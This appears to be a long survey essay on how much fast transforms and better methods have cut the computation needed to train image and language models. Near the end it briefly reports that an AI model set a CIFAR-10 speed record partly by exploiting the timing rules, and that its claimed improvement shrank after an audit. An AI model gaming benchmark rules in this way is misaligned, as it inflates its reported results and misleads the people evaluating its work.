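The outputs are $m_1 + m_2 + m_3$ and $m_2 - m_3 - m_4$. In the first, $m_2 + m_3$ simplifies to $d_1g_1 + d_2g_0 + d_2g_2$, and adding $m_1$ replaces $d_2g_0$ with $d_0g_0$, which gives $d_0g_0 + d_1g_1 + d_2g_2$. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so a program computes $u$ and $v$ only once.

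In general, computing $m$ outputs of a filter with $r$ weights takes only $m + r - 1$ multiplications, one per input. The method extends to images by applying it to rows and then columns. Computing a 2×2 block of outputs with a 3×3 kernel then takes 16 multiplications instead of 36, a reduction by a factor of 2.25. For a 4×4 block, the factor is 4. Larger blocks would reduce multiplications further, but the extra additions grow with the square of the block size, and rounding errors also grow.

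Fourier methods can also work on small blocks, but they multiply complex numbers, and each complex multiplication takes three or four ordinary ones. Lavin and Gray calculate that, with the ordinary way of multiplying complex numbers, a Fourier method needs blocks of 64×64 inputs to match the multiplication count that Winograd's method reaches with 6×6. At those sizes, a 3×3 kernel expands from 9 numbers to 4,096 with the Fourier method and to 36 with Winograd's. In their tests, Nvidia's Fourier convolution used up to 2.6 gigabytes of working memory, while their own code used at most 16 megabytes.

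On VGG, a network with only 3×3 kernels, their code was 1.48 times faster than cuDNN with a batch of 64 images and 2.26 times faster with a single image. It was 7.3 times faster with a batch of eight, but apparently only because cuDNN used its slow Fourier method by mistake. A year later, *Deep Tensor Convolution on Multicores* (2016) credited this code and the versions of it in cuDNN with the best performance on graphics processors for networks with small kernels. Standard software still includes Winograd's method, so users of image networks got a one-time speedup without having to do anything.

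### Transforms in place of attention

Most language models are Transformers, whose layers alternate between attention, which compares every token with every other, and a feed-forward part that processes each token separately. Comparing all pairs of $n$ tokens takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, so a transform that takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations looks attractive.

*FNet* (Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct attempt to speed up a neural network with a fast transform. It replaced every attention layer in BERT, a Transformer that analyses text but does not generate it, with a Fourier transform, which has no learned parameters. On GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, the smaller version scored 76.7 against BERT's 83.3, and the larger one 81.9 against 84.7. The smaller version trained 80% faster than BERT on graphics processors and 70% faster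 on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Keeping attention in the last two layers raised the smaller model's score to 80.6, and it still trained 40% to 50% faster than BERT.

The Fourier layers were about ten times faster than the attention layers they replaced, but the whole network was only 1.8 times faster because attention had taken only about half of the time per step. Lee-Thorp and colleagues also trained a version that did not mix tokens at all. It was useless at the tests, but it took 162 milliseconds per step, compared with 169 for FNet and 305 for BERT, so no replacement for attention, however fast, could have made the network more than 1.9 times faster. The speedup alone does not show that FNet used computation more efficiently than BERT, since shrinking a model also makes it faster and less accurate. Among small, fast models, FNet was more accurate than BERT for its speed, but BERT and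 the hybrid with two attention layers were better among larger ones.

Later models replaced attention with long convolutions, whose filters are as long as the text. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) used a small network to generate the filters. They multiplied the filters' outputs by other functions of the input so that the layer could respond to content, as attention does. At 335 million parameters and 2,000 tokens, Hyena predicted text as well as a Transformer with 20% fewer FLOPs. The Hyena layer was twice as fast as highly optimised attention at 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000. Based on operation counts alone, the speedup should have grown from 2 to only about 13, so the 100-fold speedup probably also depended a lot on how the two programs ran at 64,000 tokens.

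The effect on a whole model is smaller and depends mainly on the length of the text. In a standard Transformer of width $d$ (the number of values that represent each token), comparing pairs takes about $2n^2d$ operations per layer and everything else about $12nd^2$, so the comparisons make up a share of

$$\frac{n}{n + 6d}$$

With $d = 4{,}096$, this share is 8% at 2,048 tokens, 25% at 8,192 and 98% at a million. Removing a quarter of the operations, the share at 8,192 tokens, can reduce the total by at most a factor of 1.33. A model that generates text can skip about half of the comparisons, which makes the share smaller.

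*FlashFFTConv* (Fu, Kumbong and colleagues, 2023) compared the speed of models with 2.7 billion parameters. Even with the paper's much-improved FFT code, a Hyena model processed only 4% more tokens per second than an optimised Transformer on sequences of 2,000 tokens. It processed 27% more at 8,000 tokens and 50% more at 16,000.

StripedHyena 2, a family of models for DNA with up to 40 billion parameters, trains 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than optimised Transformers, according to *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Much of this speed comes from giving up the FFT. Most of the model's convolutions use short filters of about 7 or 128 weights, and the chip computes these convolutions directly as matrix products. Most of the long filters turned out to be unnecessary, as large filters had in image networks ten years earlier.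 When Ku and colleagues replaced two of every three long-filter layers with the shortest kind, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) rose only from 2.87 to 2.88. Using one layer of each length lowered it to 2.83.

Long convolutions now do best on data other than text. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) recommends them for images, volumes and physical simulations, and treats text as better suited to other designs. Its model scored 81.5% on ImageNet against 81.8% for attention. Cutting images into smaller patches, and so into more tokens, increased the saving in FLOPs from 14% to 82%. A hybrid that alternated the two kinds of layer came within 0.1 points of pure attention with about 40% fewer FLOPs. A DNA model with a billion parameters was trained on sequences of up to 16 million tokens with little loss of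 speed per chip.

### Why fewer FLOPs can take just as long

A layer can't finish before the chip has done its arithmetic, nor before the chip has moved its data. If the layer needs $F$ operations and $B$ bytes of memory traffic, and the chip manages at most $P$ operations and $W$ bytes per second, the time is at least

$$t \geq \max\left(\frac{F}{P}, \frac{B}{W}\right)$$

Reducing $F$ helps only if the first term is the larger one and $P$ stays the same. With the FFT, the first term tends to be the smaller one, and $P$ tends to change.

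$P$ changes because AI chips have special units for multiplying matrices. On Nvidia's H100, these units reach about 1,000 trillion operations per second, while the ordinary arithmetic units reach 67 trillion, so a method that can't use the matrix units has about one-fifteenth the peak speed. The FFT also does little arithmetic on each number it loads, so memory traffic usually limits its speed.

FlashFFTConv deals with both problems by doing more arithmetic. It arranges a sequence of 4,096 values as a 64×64 grid and multiplies by 64×64 matrices to transform the columns and then the rows. This takes around 520,000 multiplications and additions, over ten times the 49,000 estimated from $N \log_2 N$, but they run on the fast units. FlashFFTConv also keeps intermediate results in the small, fast memory on the chip. Convolutions ran up to 7.9 times faster than with the standard FFT code, but 1.3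 times faster at 4 million tokens, and whole convolutional models ran 1.3 to 4.4 times faster. With the same training budget, a small Hyena model could be trained on more data, and its perplexity fell from 13.4 to 11.1.

It isn't clear that running FFTs on the matrix units is still faster than using Nvidia's own optimised FFT code. Fu and colleagues found it nearly three times faster at 1,000 tokens, but *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* reports that it is generally slower.

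Skipping the FFT is sometimes faster. For FNet on TPUs, multiplying by the full Fourier matrix was faster for sequences shorter than 4,096 tokens, but on the graphics processors of the time the FFT was faster at every length tested, from 512 upwards. *Triangles Are All You Need* (2026), which describes a model of protein structure, finds that direct convolution can be faster up to a length of 2,048 on Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 chips. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that faster matrix units have raised the length at which an FFT becomes faster.

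FlashAttention, by contrast, gives a large speed-up without reducing FLOPs. For $n$ tokens, ordinary attention code computes a table of $n^2$ scores, writes it to the chip's main memory and reads it back to finish the calculation. At 8,192 tokens the table has 67 million entries, and a model has many such tables in every layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that at long lengths, moving this data takes more time than the arithmetic. FlashAttention computes the table in blocks that fit in fast memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. The result is the same apart from rounding.

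Tri Dao and colleagues introduced FlashAttention in 2022, and Poli and colleagues put it at two to four times faster than the standard attention code. In one test by Dao and colleagues, it did 13% more FLOPs than ordinary attention, because it recomputes scores during training instead of storing them, but it moved about a ninth of the data and took less than a fifth of the time. GPT-2, a small language model, trained about 1.7 times faster with FlashAttention than with an already optimised program. This speedup made it harder for FFT-based layers to compete with attention.

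### Hadamard transforms and low precision

The Hadamard transform resembles the Fourier transform but uses only the factors 1 and −1, so its fast version takes $n \log_2 n$ additions and subtractions and, apart from a final scaling, no multiplications. Engineers use it to help language models run with very short numbers, such as four-bit integers, which can take only 16 values. A few of the numbers inside these models are much larger than the rest. The rounding grid has to cover them, which makes its steps too coarse for the other numbers.

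The transform spreads a large value over many positions. For example, it turns $(8, 0, 0, 0)$ into $(4, 4, 4, 4)$, which halves the largest value, so the grid can be twice as fine. If $H$ is the scaled transform, $x$ the values and $M$ the weights they multiply, $xM = (xH)(H^{\top}M)$, so the layer's output changes only through rounding. Engineers can compute $H^{\top}M$ in advance.

QuaRot, a 2024 method that uses Hadamard transforms, stored and computed nearly everything in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with four-bit numbers. The model kept 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tests and processed prompts more than twice as fast in the best case. In 2025 Nvidia also used Hadamard transforms to train a 12-billion-parameter model with four-bit arithmetic. The speedup comes from the shorter numbers, and the transform adds a few operations to make them usable.

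### AlphaEvolve and faster matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, so a faster method for it would speed up nearly every layer. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to score them, found a method that needs only 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

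This is a mathematical advance, but it saves only 2% of the multiplications, and networks rarely use even Strassen's method. Lavin and Gray point out that each application of Strassen's method reduces the arithmetic by a factor of only 8/7 while halving every dimension of the matrices, and chips handle small matrices less efficiently.

AlphaEvolve's more useful result for training was a better way to divide large matrix products into pieces that suit Google's chips. This made one important routine in the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models, 23% faster on average and reduced the total training time by 1%. The routine had therefore taken up only around 5% of the training time.

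### How much of the long-run trend do these gains explain?

Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation language models need to reach a given performance has halved about every eight months. The table converts speedups of whole models into months of progress at that rate.

| Change | Whole-model speed-up | Months of progress at the eight-month rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hyena instead of a Transformer, 2,000 tokens | 1.04 | 0.5 |
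| Hyena instead of a Transformer, 16,000 tokens | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| StripedHyena 2 instead of a Transformer, on DNA | 1.2 to 2.9 | 2 to 12 |
| FlashAttention, training GPT-2 | 1.7 | 6 |
| AlphaEvolve's division of matrix products | 1.01 | 0.1 |

None of these is worth much more than a year of progress, and their gains can't be added together, because Hyena and FlashAttention are competing ways to deal with the same bottleneck. The result is similar for image networks. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold fall in training computation between 2012 and 2019, which is about five and a half halvings, and fast convolution is worth roughly one halving.

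The comparison somewhat understates the contribution of fast transforms, because the measured trend mostly leaves them out. The approximation $C \approx 6ND$ depends only on the number of parameters and training tokens. A faster way to compute the same layer changes neither, so its measured gain is zero even if it saves time and money. Researchers usually count the FLOPs of an image network as if it computed every convolution directly, which also hides the gain. Lavin and Gray used this convention to report 9.4 trillion "effective" operations per second on a chip that could do at most 7 trillion. The savings from fast transforms therefore mostly come on top of the measured trend, but the speed-ups in whole networks suggest that they are modest.

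The main exception is very long inputs. FlashFFTConv let a DNA model read 2.3 million base pairs at once, enough for the longest human genes. At that length, comparing every position with every other would make up nearly all of a Transformer's operations, so fast transforms could reduce the total by a factor of a hundred or more. But few people would have tried to train a Transformer on such sequences, so this saving is weak evidence of how much less computation existing tasks now need.

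## How much less computation does it take to train an image classifier than in 2012?

Hernandez and Brown found that training an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. A slightly different procedure could have given a 30-fold reduction, which would still be well above the 11-fold gain from Moore's law. A later statistical study found faster progress, but with much more uncertainty. No one seems to have extended the ImageNet series past 2019, and the newer evidence comes mainly from speed records on a much smaller set of images.

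### How Hernandez and Brown got 44

The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy (the correct label is among the network's five best guesses). Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet and fourteen later networks, mostly with the example code that comes with the PyTorch software library. They recorded how many epochs (passes through the 1.28 million training images) each network needed to reach the target. The figures for one more network, EfficientNet-b0, came from its developers. The computation for each network is

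$$\text{training FLOPs} = 3 \times \text{FLOPs per image} \times \text{images per epoch} \times \text{epochs}$$

The FLOPs per image cover only the calculation of an output. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, hence the factor of 3. AlexNet needs 0.77 billion FLOPs per image and 90 epochs, for a total of $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs. EfficientNet-b0 needs 0.39 billion per image and 4 epochs, for a total of $6.0 \times 10^{15}$, which is 44 times less.

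The table shows the networks that held the record, with dates from the summary that OpenAI, where both researchers worked, published alongside the paper.

| Network | Date | Epochs to target | Billion FLOPs per image | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
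| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

Overall, training for fewer epochs reduced computation by a factor of 22, and using less computation per epoch reduced it by a further factor of 2, but their relative contributions changed over time. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many FLOPs per image as AlexNet but took less computation to train because it needed only 8 epochs. MobileNet and ShuffleNet, designed for phones, needed more epochs than GoogLeNet but far fewer FLOPs per image. EfficientNet-b0 uses nearly three times as many FLOPs per image as ShuffleNet v2 but needs a fifth of the epochs.

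The other ten networks never held the record for least computation. VGG-11 needed 38% more computation than AlexNet, and ResNet-50 needed nearly twice as much as GoogLeNet. Both end up far more accurate than AlexNet, but they are larger than necessary to match it. The 44-fold reduction therefore applies to the network known to reach AlexNet's accuracy with the least computation. Comparing a typical network from each year would have shown much less progress.

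Hernandez and Brown express the trend as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, a little slower than the 13-month doubling in Bixby's benchmark for mixed-integer programming. The 44-fold reduction in operations is separate from the 11-fold gain from Moore's law, which only makes each operation cheaper. Together, the two would make training about 480 times cheaper. People sometimes take the 11 to be part of the 44. One reader of *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a blog post about the result, asked whether this left only a factor of 4 for software, and another reader replied that Moore's law affects only the price of each operation.

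### Which ideas produced the gain

Hernandez and Brown credit five developments:

- **Sparsity** means leaving out many of the connections between feature maps. It was the main inspiration for GoogLeNet, which was 4.3 times more efficient than AlexNet.
- **Batch normalisation** rescales the values inside a network during training so that they keep a standard average and spread. Its inventors reported that it reduced the computation needed to match an earlier network 14-fold.
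- **Residual connections** add a block's input to its output, so the block has to learn only a correction.
- **Appropriate scaling** means choosing a network of the right size for the target. Shrinking ResNet-50 to suit AlexNet's accuracy saved a factor of 2.1.
- **Architecture search** leaves part of the design to a program. EfficientNet-b0, which came out of such a search, needed 1.8 times less computation than ShuffleNet v2.

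These factors overlap, so they can't be multiplied together. Multiplying the factors for sparsity and batch normalisation alone would give 60, but ShuffleNet v2, which uses both as well as residual connections, achieved only 25. Hernandez and Brown tried to isolate the effect of batch normalisation by training a ShuffleNet without it, but the network did not learn at all. They mostly had to rely on the inventors' accounts of what produced the gains, and they point out that inventors have a reason to emphasise novelty.

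A cleaner experiment on a smaller scale suggests why such factors are hard to assign. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. One trick was to initialize most layers so that part of their output copied their input. Adding it to a simple program shortened training from 21 epochs to 18, and removing it from the finished program lengthened training from 9.9 epochs to 12.8. The trick saved about three epochs in both cases, which was 14% of the training in the simple program but 23% in the finished one. Most of the other tricks also saved a fixed number of epochs, so the percentage each one saves depends on when it is added.

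### Translation, Go and Dota

Hernandez and Brown found faster progress on other tasks, over shorter periods. For translation from English to French, they estimate that training the 2014 system Seq2Seq took $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. A Transformer matched it three years later about 20% of the way through a run of $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, so the gain is

$$\frac{4.0 \times 10^{19}}{0.20 \times 3.3 \times 10^{18}} \approx 61$$

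or a doubling every six months. Against GNMT, a stronger translation system from 2016, the Transformer's gain was 9-fold in one year. In the board game Go, AlphaZero reached the level of its predecessor AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less computation about a year later. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 to the same skill with 5 times less computation after only two months.

Each of these comparisons involves just two systems, and in Go and Dota a single group was improving its own work. The Dota figure overstates the gain most, because the game changed about every two weeks during the original ten months of training and part of the computation went into adapting to new rules. Researchers also tend to use a lot of computation to achieve something for the first time and find the easy reductions afterwards, so measurements over a short period right after a breakthrough will probably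 show rapid improvement. The translation figures are better evidence that the rate for images is not unusually high.

### How much does the procedure matter?

AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training epochs, only 0.3 points below the target. If its developers had stopped there in 2012 and that accuracy had become the target, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown report this and say they saw no simple way to avoid the problem.

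The schedule for the step size (how far each update moves the parameters) has an even larger effect. PyTorch's suggested schedule cuts the step size tenfold every 30 epochs, and many networks reached the target at epoch 31, right after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown therefore smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. If GoogLeNet had reached the target at epoch 31 instead of epoch 8, its gain over AlexNet would have been 1.1 instead of 4.3. The smoothing raises the estimate, but it seems fair. The target is AlexNet's final accuracy, and smoothing barely changed the final accuracy of the other networks, so it probably would have helped AlexNet little.

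Most of the other omissions push the estimate down:

- The copy of AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown trained probably started from better initial values than the original did.
- Designers tuned the newer networks for high final accuracy, not for reaching 79.1% quickly.
- The series starts with AlexNet and so gives no credit for AlexNet itself, although older methods might have needed vastly more computation to match it. Hernandez and Brown suggest that first-time capabilities like this one could be worth a factor of 100 or more, but this is an argument and not a measurement.
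- Lower-precision arithmetic, faster code and fuller use of each chip don't count, because they save time and money but not FLOPs.

Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run. Including the computation used to find a design could raise or lower the estimated savings. The search that produced EfficientNet-b0 also took computation, so leaving it out makes the model look more efficient, but some newer methods are easier to tune and so need fewer trial runs. A 30- to 44-fold reduction seems a reasonable estimate for reaching AlexNet's accuracy, though it probably understates progress in image classification as a whole.

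As a check, Hernandez and Brown repeated the calculation for ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9% and found a doubling time of 17 months. This provides only limited support, because the comparison has just two networks and the published numbers don't quite agree. A tenfold gain in four years would mean a doubling about every 14 months, and the two totals in OpenAI's summary differ by a factor of 23 rather than 10.

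### A faster estimate from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, trained no networks. They collected the published accuracy of more than a hundred models from the preceding decade, estimated the computation behind each, and fitted a type of scaling law in which methods improve with time. If $P$ is the share of test images for which the model's single best guess is right, then

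$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D)$$

$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}\,(\text{year} - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln(\text{FLOPs})$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $D$ has the same form as $C$ but with training images in place of FLOPs. Too little computation or too little data can therefore hold accuracy down. One year of progress raises $C$ by $\alpha_{\text{year}}$, and a doubling of computation raises it by $\alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln 2$. Progress is therefore worth one doubling of computation every

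$$T = \frac{\alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln 2}{\alpha_{\text{year}}} \text{ years}$$

The fitted values, 0.154 and 0.159, give about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the model to many resampled versions of the data and got an average of 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. That average is close to the eight months that Ho and colleagues later estimated for language models.

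The interval is extremely wide. Over seven years, a doubling every 8.95 months gives a factor of about 670, but the slow end of the interval gives a factor of 10 and the fast end gives 13 million. The slow end is slightly slower than Moore's law, so this study alone is not enough to establish that algorithms improved faster than chips. The interval also includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

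Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their central estimate of progress is faster than Hernandez and Brown's. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which older networks can reach with moderately more computation, whereas they might need almost unlimited computation to match the best recent models. Their own fitted model suggests that this can't explain the gap, though it is true in principle. In that model, the computation needed halves every 7.7 months for a target of 60% best-guess accuracy (roughly AlexNet's level), every 6.7 months for 80% and every 0.7 months for 88%. Only the 88% target changes the answer much, and at AlexNet's level the model still implies progress about twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown measured.

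Their other reason is that retraining old networks with modern software libraries makes the designs look better than they were. But Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library does not change the count.

Noise in the data may be a better explanation. Most papers don't report their training computation, so Erdil and Besiroglu inferred it from the network's design and training length, or from chip time and an assumed rate of use. Random errors in these figures make computation appear to have a smaller effect than it does. Because newer models also use more computation, some of the effect of computation would show up in the fit as an effect of publication year. Both errors would make the estimated doubling time too short.

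The same study uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for rising accuracy between algorithms, computation and data. To compare an old model with a new one, Erdil and Besiroglu switched the year, the computation and the data one at a time from the old values to the new, and noted the predicted gain at each step. The gains depend on the order of the switches, so they averaged over all six orders. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, algorithms account for 65% of the gain and computation for 35%. Between ResNet-50 and ViT-e, a very large Transformer for images, algorithms account for 34%, computation for 41% and data for 25%. In a summary of the work, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they put the overall split at roughly 45% computation, 45% algorithms and 10% data. These shares of the gain in accuracy depend on how fast developers increased spending as well as on how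 fast methods improved.

### Image training since 2019

OpenAI said in 2020 that it would track efficiency records publicly, but the newest entry in its ImageNet table is EfficientNet from May 2019. The other long series comes from DAWNBench, a public contest that Stanford University researchers ran from 2017 to 2020, which measured the money and time needed to reach 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The $12.60 record that Hernandez and Brown cite dates from September 2018, and the last record, in March 2020, was $7.43, according to the final results on Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* page. That is a 313-fold reduction from Hernandez and Brown's starting cost of $2,323. DAWNBench's own account of its early results gives the original cost as $1,112.64, which would make the reduction 150-fold.

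The five cheapest and five fastest entries all used ResNet-50, a design from 2015. DAWNBench's results therefore mostly reflect better training methods, better code and cheaper chips, rather than the improvements in network design that Hernandez and Brown measured. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018) attributes the results of an entry by fast.ai, a small research and teaching group, to training techniques from research papers that most of the field had overlooked. Faster training could also cost more. The team behind the $7.43 record used one machine, and when it used 16 machines to finish in under three minutes, the cost rose to $14.42.

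MLPerf, the industry benchmark that replaced DAWNBench, has since stopped testing image classifiers. MLCommons' *Reference implementations of training benchmarks* lists ResNet-50 for the 2024 round but not for the next one. NVIDIA (2026) gives record times for seven tests in the June 2026 round, and the only one involving images uses an image-generation model.

AlgoPerf, a benchmark that began as a competition, isolates the effect of the training algorithm by fixing the network and the hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first-round winner, Distributed Shampoo, was about 28% faster on average than a well-tuned standard method. Its lead was larger on an ImageNet Transformer, which it trained in 43% of the allotted time, compared with 91% for the standard method. On ResNet-50, however, Distributed Shampoo did not reliably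 reach the target, and only one other entry did.

The newest round required a single configuration for nine different tasks. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the runner-up as essentially a well-tuned version of AdamW, a long-established training algorithm. Rankings also depended on the targets. The newer algorithm Muon came sixth, but would have come first if every target had been 12% easier. Better training algorithms alone therefore seem to give gains of tens of percent, occasionally a factor of two, which is much smaller than the overall factor of 44.

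Records for the time to train a CIFAR-10 classifier to 94% accuracy on one Nvidia A100 chip run continuously up to 2026. Jordan converts a 2019 record, set on an older chip, to an A100 equivalent of 10.4 seconds. The record fell to 6.3 seconds in 2023 and 3.29 in 2024, and Jordan later reduced it to 2.59. Hiverge then reached 1.98 seconds. In 2026 Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, reached 1.83 seconds, as Fulcrum (2026) reports in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Fable's program starts with images shrunk to 24×24 pixels and later moves to full size, a technique that ImageNet contestants had used for years. Fable also exploited the timing rules, for example by letting the chip cool down before the clock started. Its measured improvement was 22%, but this fell to 7.6% after people audited its best program.

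Training time fell from 10.4 to 1.83 seconds in about seven years, a 5.7-fold gain. That is a halving every 33 months, which is slower than Moore's law, though since 2023 the halving time has been closer to 20 months. These figures measure time, not FLOPs, so they include gains from better use of the chip. Jordan gained 14% by compiling the program, without changing the arithmetic. The conversion from the older chip is also rough, since Jordan's code page, *cifar10 airbench*, gives at least 8 seconds for the same 2019 record.

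The best comparison in FLOPs is with 2011, when the leading CIFAR-10 method used 26 times as much computation as Jordan's 2024 program and reached only 80.5% accuracy. The computation needed to reach 80.5% has therefore fallen more than 26-fold, probably much more, but no one seems to have measured the reduction.

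## How fast has language-model training become more efficient?

The computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of ability has probably fallen several-fold every year, which is faster than chips have improved. Published central estimates range from about 2.5-fold to 60-fold a year, and some have error ranges wider than that. Nearly all of these estimates come from comparing existing models. Controlled experiments, in which the same people train models with old and new methods side by side, are rare.

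Researchers estimate these efficiency gains in two main ways. Some fit a statistical model that predicts a language model's error from its size, training data and date. Others choose a level of capability and track the least computation anyone has used to reach it. In both cases, they attribute to better methods any improvement that growth in computation can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't attribute to more labour or capital. A residual also includes everything else the analysis leaves out, such as better training data.

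### A scaling law that includes the date

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models tested on three standard bodies of text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which come from Wikipedia, and the Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper articles. They took the results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 models they had the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data that the analysis needed. They then removed about 50 more by keeping at most three models per paper, because models from the same paper tend to share their methods.

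Their statistical model treats better methods as if they gave a network more parameters and more data than it really has:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)} \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the publication date and $Y_0$ a reference date. Putting these into the usual scaling law gives

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_{\text{param}}}}\, e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta_{\text{data}}}}\, e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)}$$

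where $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ is the product of $\alpha'$ and $\alpha_{\text{param}}$, and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ the product of $\beta'$ and $\beta_{\text{data}}$. A developer can shrink the last term by adding data, at a rate that depends on $\beta_{\text{data}}$, or by waiting for better methods, at a rate that depends on $\beta_{\text{year}}$. The data needed for a fixed loss therefore halve every

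$$T_D = \frac{\beta_{\text{data}}}{\beta_{\text{year}}} \ln 2 \text{ years}$$

and the same formula with the $\alpha$s gives $T_N$, the halving time for parameters. Training computation is proportional to $ND$, so the two savings multiply and their rates add:

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

If the parameters and the data needed each halved every 16 months, the computation needed would halve every 8.

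Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula. They compared them by repeatedly leaving out one language model, fitting the formula to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing model's result. The version they chose has separate constants $A$ and $B$ for each body of text but the same exponents throughout, and it drops $E$, which they could not estimate reliably from the data. Its predictions matched the left-out results well ($R^2$ of about 0.91). Versions in which the exponents change over time did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether better methods save the same proportion of computation at every scale.

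The first version of the paper, from March 2024, estimated a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The latest version, in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings, also estimates eight months but gives a wider interval of about 2 to 22 months, which it labels 90% rather than 95%. The paper's preferred formula alone gives 6.1 months, and pooling all the formulas gives 7.5. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, attributes the wider interval to updated data.

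The new interval corresponds to progress of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The abstract still calls the rate "substantially faster than hardware gains per Moore's Law". That is true of the central estimate, 2.8-fold a year, but hardly true of the slow end, which is about the same as the recent rate of improvement in AI chips.

Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the pooled rate implies that better methods had the same effect as increasing computation about 22,000-fold. Over the same period, the physical computation used in the largest training runs grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Few early researchers trained models large enough for such a comparison, so its absence is weak evidence against the trend, but the 22,000-fold figure is still an extrapolation. When they used Shapley values to divide the credit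 for lower error, better methods accounted for 44% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 24% of the improvement from the 2012 network to GPT-3. The likely reason is that growth in computation sped up, since they found no strong evidence that methods improved faster or slower after any particular year.

### Developers with different methods in the same year

The formula gives all models from the same date equally good methods. As Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out, this would mean that no company ever has better methods than its rivals, or than a university group. Whitfill adds a term $\epsilon$ for how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the average for the date:

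$$D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)+\epsilon}$$

Developers decide how much to train after seeing in small experiments how well their methods work, so $\epsilon$ is probably related to the amount of data and can bias the estimates rather than only add noise. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the fit will attribute to the data some of what the methods achieved. The estimate of $\beta_{\text{data}}$ will then be too high, and the estimated rate of progress, $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta_{\text{data}}$, will be too low. The bias can also go the other way. A company with much better methods may be able to beat its competitors with a modest amount of data and have no reason to use more. Data will then look less useful than they are, and progress will look too fast.

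Whitfill simulated the effect using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data, with made-up losses in which methods improved by 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These results depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to guess, but the real differences may well be large. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that technology specific to one developer can change the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61.

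Experiments that keep the methods fixed and vary only the amount of data give a $\beta_{\text{data}}$ of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If the experiments are right, the fit overstates the growth rate about ninefold. The halving time would then be six years instead of eight months, which is 1.12-fold progress a year, much slower than progress in chips.

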